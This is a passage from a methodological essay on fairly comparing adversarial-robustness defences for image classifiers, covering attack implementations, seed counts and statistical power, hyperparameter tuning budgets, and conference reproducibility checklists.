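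A comparison should test both defences with the same attack and the same implementation of it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from all the attacks they tested. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with one software library and 26% with another. A defence tested with the weaker implementation would look more robust even if it were not.

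They also gave every attack the same number of queries to the network, since extra restarts and tuning would give some attacks an unfair advantage. This limit is right for ranking attacks, but someone comparing two defences has no reason to impose it and should test both with the strongest attack their computing resources allow.

Suppose the protocol produces these (invented) results for two defences:

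| | Robust accuracy with five new seeds (%) | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 50.3, 50.6, 50.5, 50.2, 50.4 | 50.4 | 0.16 |
| Defence B | 49.9, 50.2, 49.7, 50.0, 50.2 | 50.0 | 0.21 |

The lead of 0.4 points has a standard error of 0.12, and a t-test gives a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.67. Someone who retrains both winners and tests them on the same images should therefore expect A to lead on average.

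The choice of test images also adds uncertainty, which more seeds can't remove. Suppose that on 4% of the 10,000 test images, one method nearly always succeeds and the other nearly always fails. This adds a standard error of 0.2 points. The interval that accounts for both seeds and images runs from about −0.1 to 0.9 points, so the lead might not hold on other images. The protocol therefore includes publishing results for each image, so that researchers can resample the images and seeds together instead of guessing how often the methods disagree.

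The choice of test also matters with so few runs. AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2023) gives the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results by rank, as an example of a suitable test. With five pairs, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so it cannot reach the 5% level. Runs of two different methods have no natural pairing either. A rank test for unpaired results can give a p-value as low as 0.008 with five runs per method, but no lower than 0.1 with three.

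### How many seeds a small gain needs

Let δ be the true gain, σ the seed spread of both methods and n the number of seeds for each. The difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it:

$$\delta = (1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^{2}.$$

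For a gain of 0.3 points and a spread of 0.2, this gives n = 7. A t-test needs about eight runs because it also estimates the spread from them. With the protocol's five seeds, the test would detect such a gain only about 55% of the time, and the smallest gain it would detect 80% of the time is 0.4 points.

The number of seeds needed rises quickly with the spread. Detecting the same gain takes 28 seeds per method at a spread of 0.4 and 86 at 0.7. Using too few seeds also exaggerates the gains that get published. With three seeds per method and a measured spread of 0.2, a difference must reach 0.45 points to be significant. If the true gain is 0.3 points, any significant result overstates it by at least half.

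The two methods in a comparison don't need the same number of seeds. In Pan and Yao's results, N-FGSM is noisier than PGD-AT with weight averaging (a spread of 0.41 points against 0.15) but much faster to train. Detecting a 0.3-point difference between them would take 17 runs of each, or 42 GPU hours. Five runs of PGD-AT and 25 of N-FGSM would detect the same difference in 23 GPU hours. These numbers are rough because a spread estimated from three runs can be anywhere from about a sixth of the true value to nearly twice it.

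### Sensitivity and fixed settings

A method may win only at one exact configuration that other people are unlikely to find. Reporting scores for nearby configurations reveals this. With three hyperparameters, moving each one step up and one step down takes six more runs, which total 12 hours for PGD-AT with weight averaging and three hours for N-FGSM.

Changing one setting at a time can still mislead, as it did when Pang and colleagues increased the batch size without adjusting the learning rate. The random search already covers some combinations of settings, so plotting all 20 scores against each setting is a useful supplement that needs no extra runs.

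Another approach is to use one configuration for every dataset, as *SORA* does for its own method. This prevents researchers from tuning separately for each row of a results table, and it suits users who don't have the resources to search for settings. But it penalises a method whose best setting changes with the data in a predictable way. To test the configuration fairly, researchers should hold out at least one dataset when choosing it.

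The choice of datasets can also determine which defence ranks first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warns that when researchers average scores over several tasks, one bad result can keep a method from ranking well. A defence that fails on medical images but does well on photographs could rank high or low, depending on how many datasets of each kind the researchers included. Separate results for each dataset are more informative than the average.

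### Objections to equal tuning and a cheaper minimum

The most serious objection is that small groups don't have the compute for all this. Two and a half days on one GPU is manageable, but a paper may compare its defence with four baselines on three datasets. If only well-funded groups can publish comparisons, the field loses good ideas. NeurIPS recognises a similar problem in its competitions, where reviewers consider whether the rules help groups with fewer resources, for example by limiting compute.

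Another objection to retuning baselines is that authors know their own method best. An outsider may do worse with 20 trials than the authors did with one, so a retuned baseline may still be unfair. Authors could help by publishing their search ranges. Researchers can also send the retuned results to the baseline's authors before publication and ask whether anything looks wrong. This takes a few emails and would probably catch many bad ranges, though authors may not reply if the method is old.

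Giving every method the same number of trials can also disadvantage those with more settings, because 20 trials cover their range more thinly. Whether this is unfair depends on the claim. Someone who can run only 20 trials will get less from such a method, so a comparison meant for them should include that disadvantage. A claim about the method's best performance needs a larger search, continued until extra trials stop helping. Equal compute would give a very different comparison, because N-FGSM could try 72 configurations in the 39 hours that PGD-AT with weight averaging needs for 20.

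A group with little compute could try five configurations per method, varying only the learning rate and weight decay, then train the best configuration for each method with three new seeds. This takes 20 GPU hours for the same two methods, instead of 62. The baseline should start from its best published settings rather than those in the original paper. With a spread of 0.2 points, three seeds are enough to reliably detect gains of about 0.6 points, so the group shouldn't claim that one method is better if its lead is smaller than that.

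If even that is too much, the group can run the baseline in a good published configuration, run its own method without any hyperparameter search, and report that it did this. A win is still informative, because the new method had no tuning advantage. Almost everyone who can train the networks can also record the number of discarded runs and test with AutoAttack.

### What conferences ask authors to report

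Several conferences ask for part of this information. In its 2026 guidelines, IJCAI asks authors for the number and range of values they tried for each hyper-parameter and the criterion they used to choose the final setting. AAAI's 2023 checklist had the same item. The item covers the search range but not the tuning budget, because three values for each of four settings could mean 81 configurations in a full grid or nine if the authors changed one setting at a time.

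ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from its 2021 conference on language processing, includes the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the bounds for each hyper-parameter, and the validation score corresponding to each test result. The *NLP Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) adds the total computational budget, for example in GPU hours. With these items, readers could answer most questions about a hyper-parameter search, provided authors reported them separately for the baselines.

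NeurIPS (2022) asked more broadly whether authors had specified their hyper-parameters and how they chose them, and whether they had reported error bars. An author could answer "by grid search" without giving the grid. The *Paper Information Checklist*, a copy of the NeurIPS form printed in April 2026, also lets authors answer "no" if they give a good reason, such as that error bars would take too much computation. This is a sensible concession to small groups, but having a good reason to omit error bars doesn't make a narrow lead more convincing.

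The checklist by Carlini and colleagues is specific to adversarial defences, but it has no item on how researchers searched for the defence's own settings. An author can therefore answer every item truthfully and still have given the baseline a poor search range. The checklist does cover the attack thoroughly, including its hyper-parameters and whether it has converged, and it also covers the release of code and trained models. Carlini and colleagues warn that completing a checklist without thinking can do more harm than good.

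### Questions to ask of a results table

A reader can learn a lot about a comparison from the answers to these questions:

- Did the researchers train the baseline themselves, and how many configurations did they try for it and for the new defence?
- Did each search range extend beyond the best value on both sides?
- Which images and which attack did they use to choose the configuration and the checkpoint?
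- Is each score a mean over new seeds, a single run or the best of several?
- Is the lead large compared with the seed spread and the error from the test images?
- Did both methods face the same strong attack, run with the same code?
- How much clean accuracy did each method give up?
- Does the claim concern one trained network, or what other people should expect when they train with the method?

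If a paper doesn't answer the first question, a lead of one or two points could come entirely from tuning, since changing weight decay alone shifted PGD-AT's score by nearly six points.
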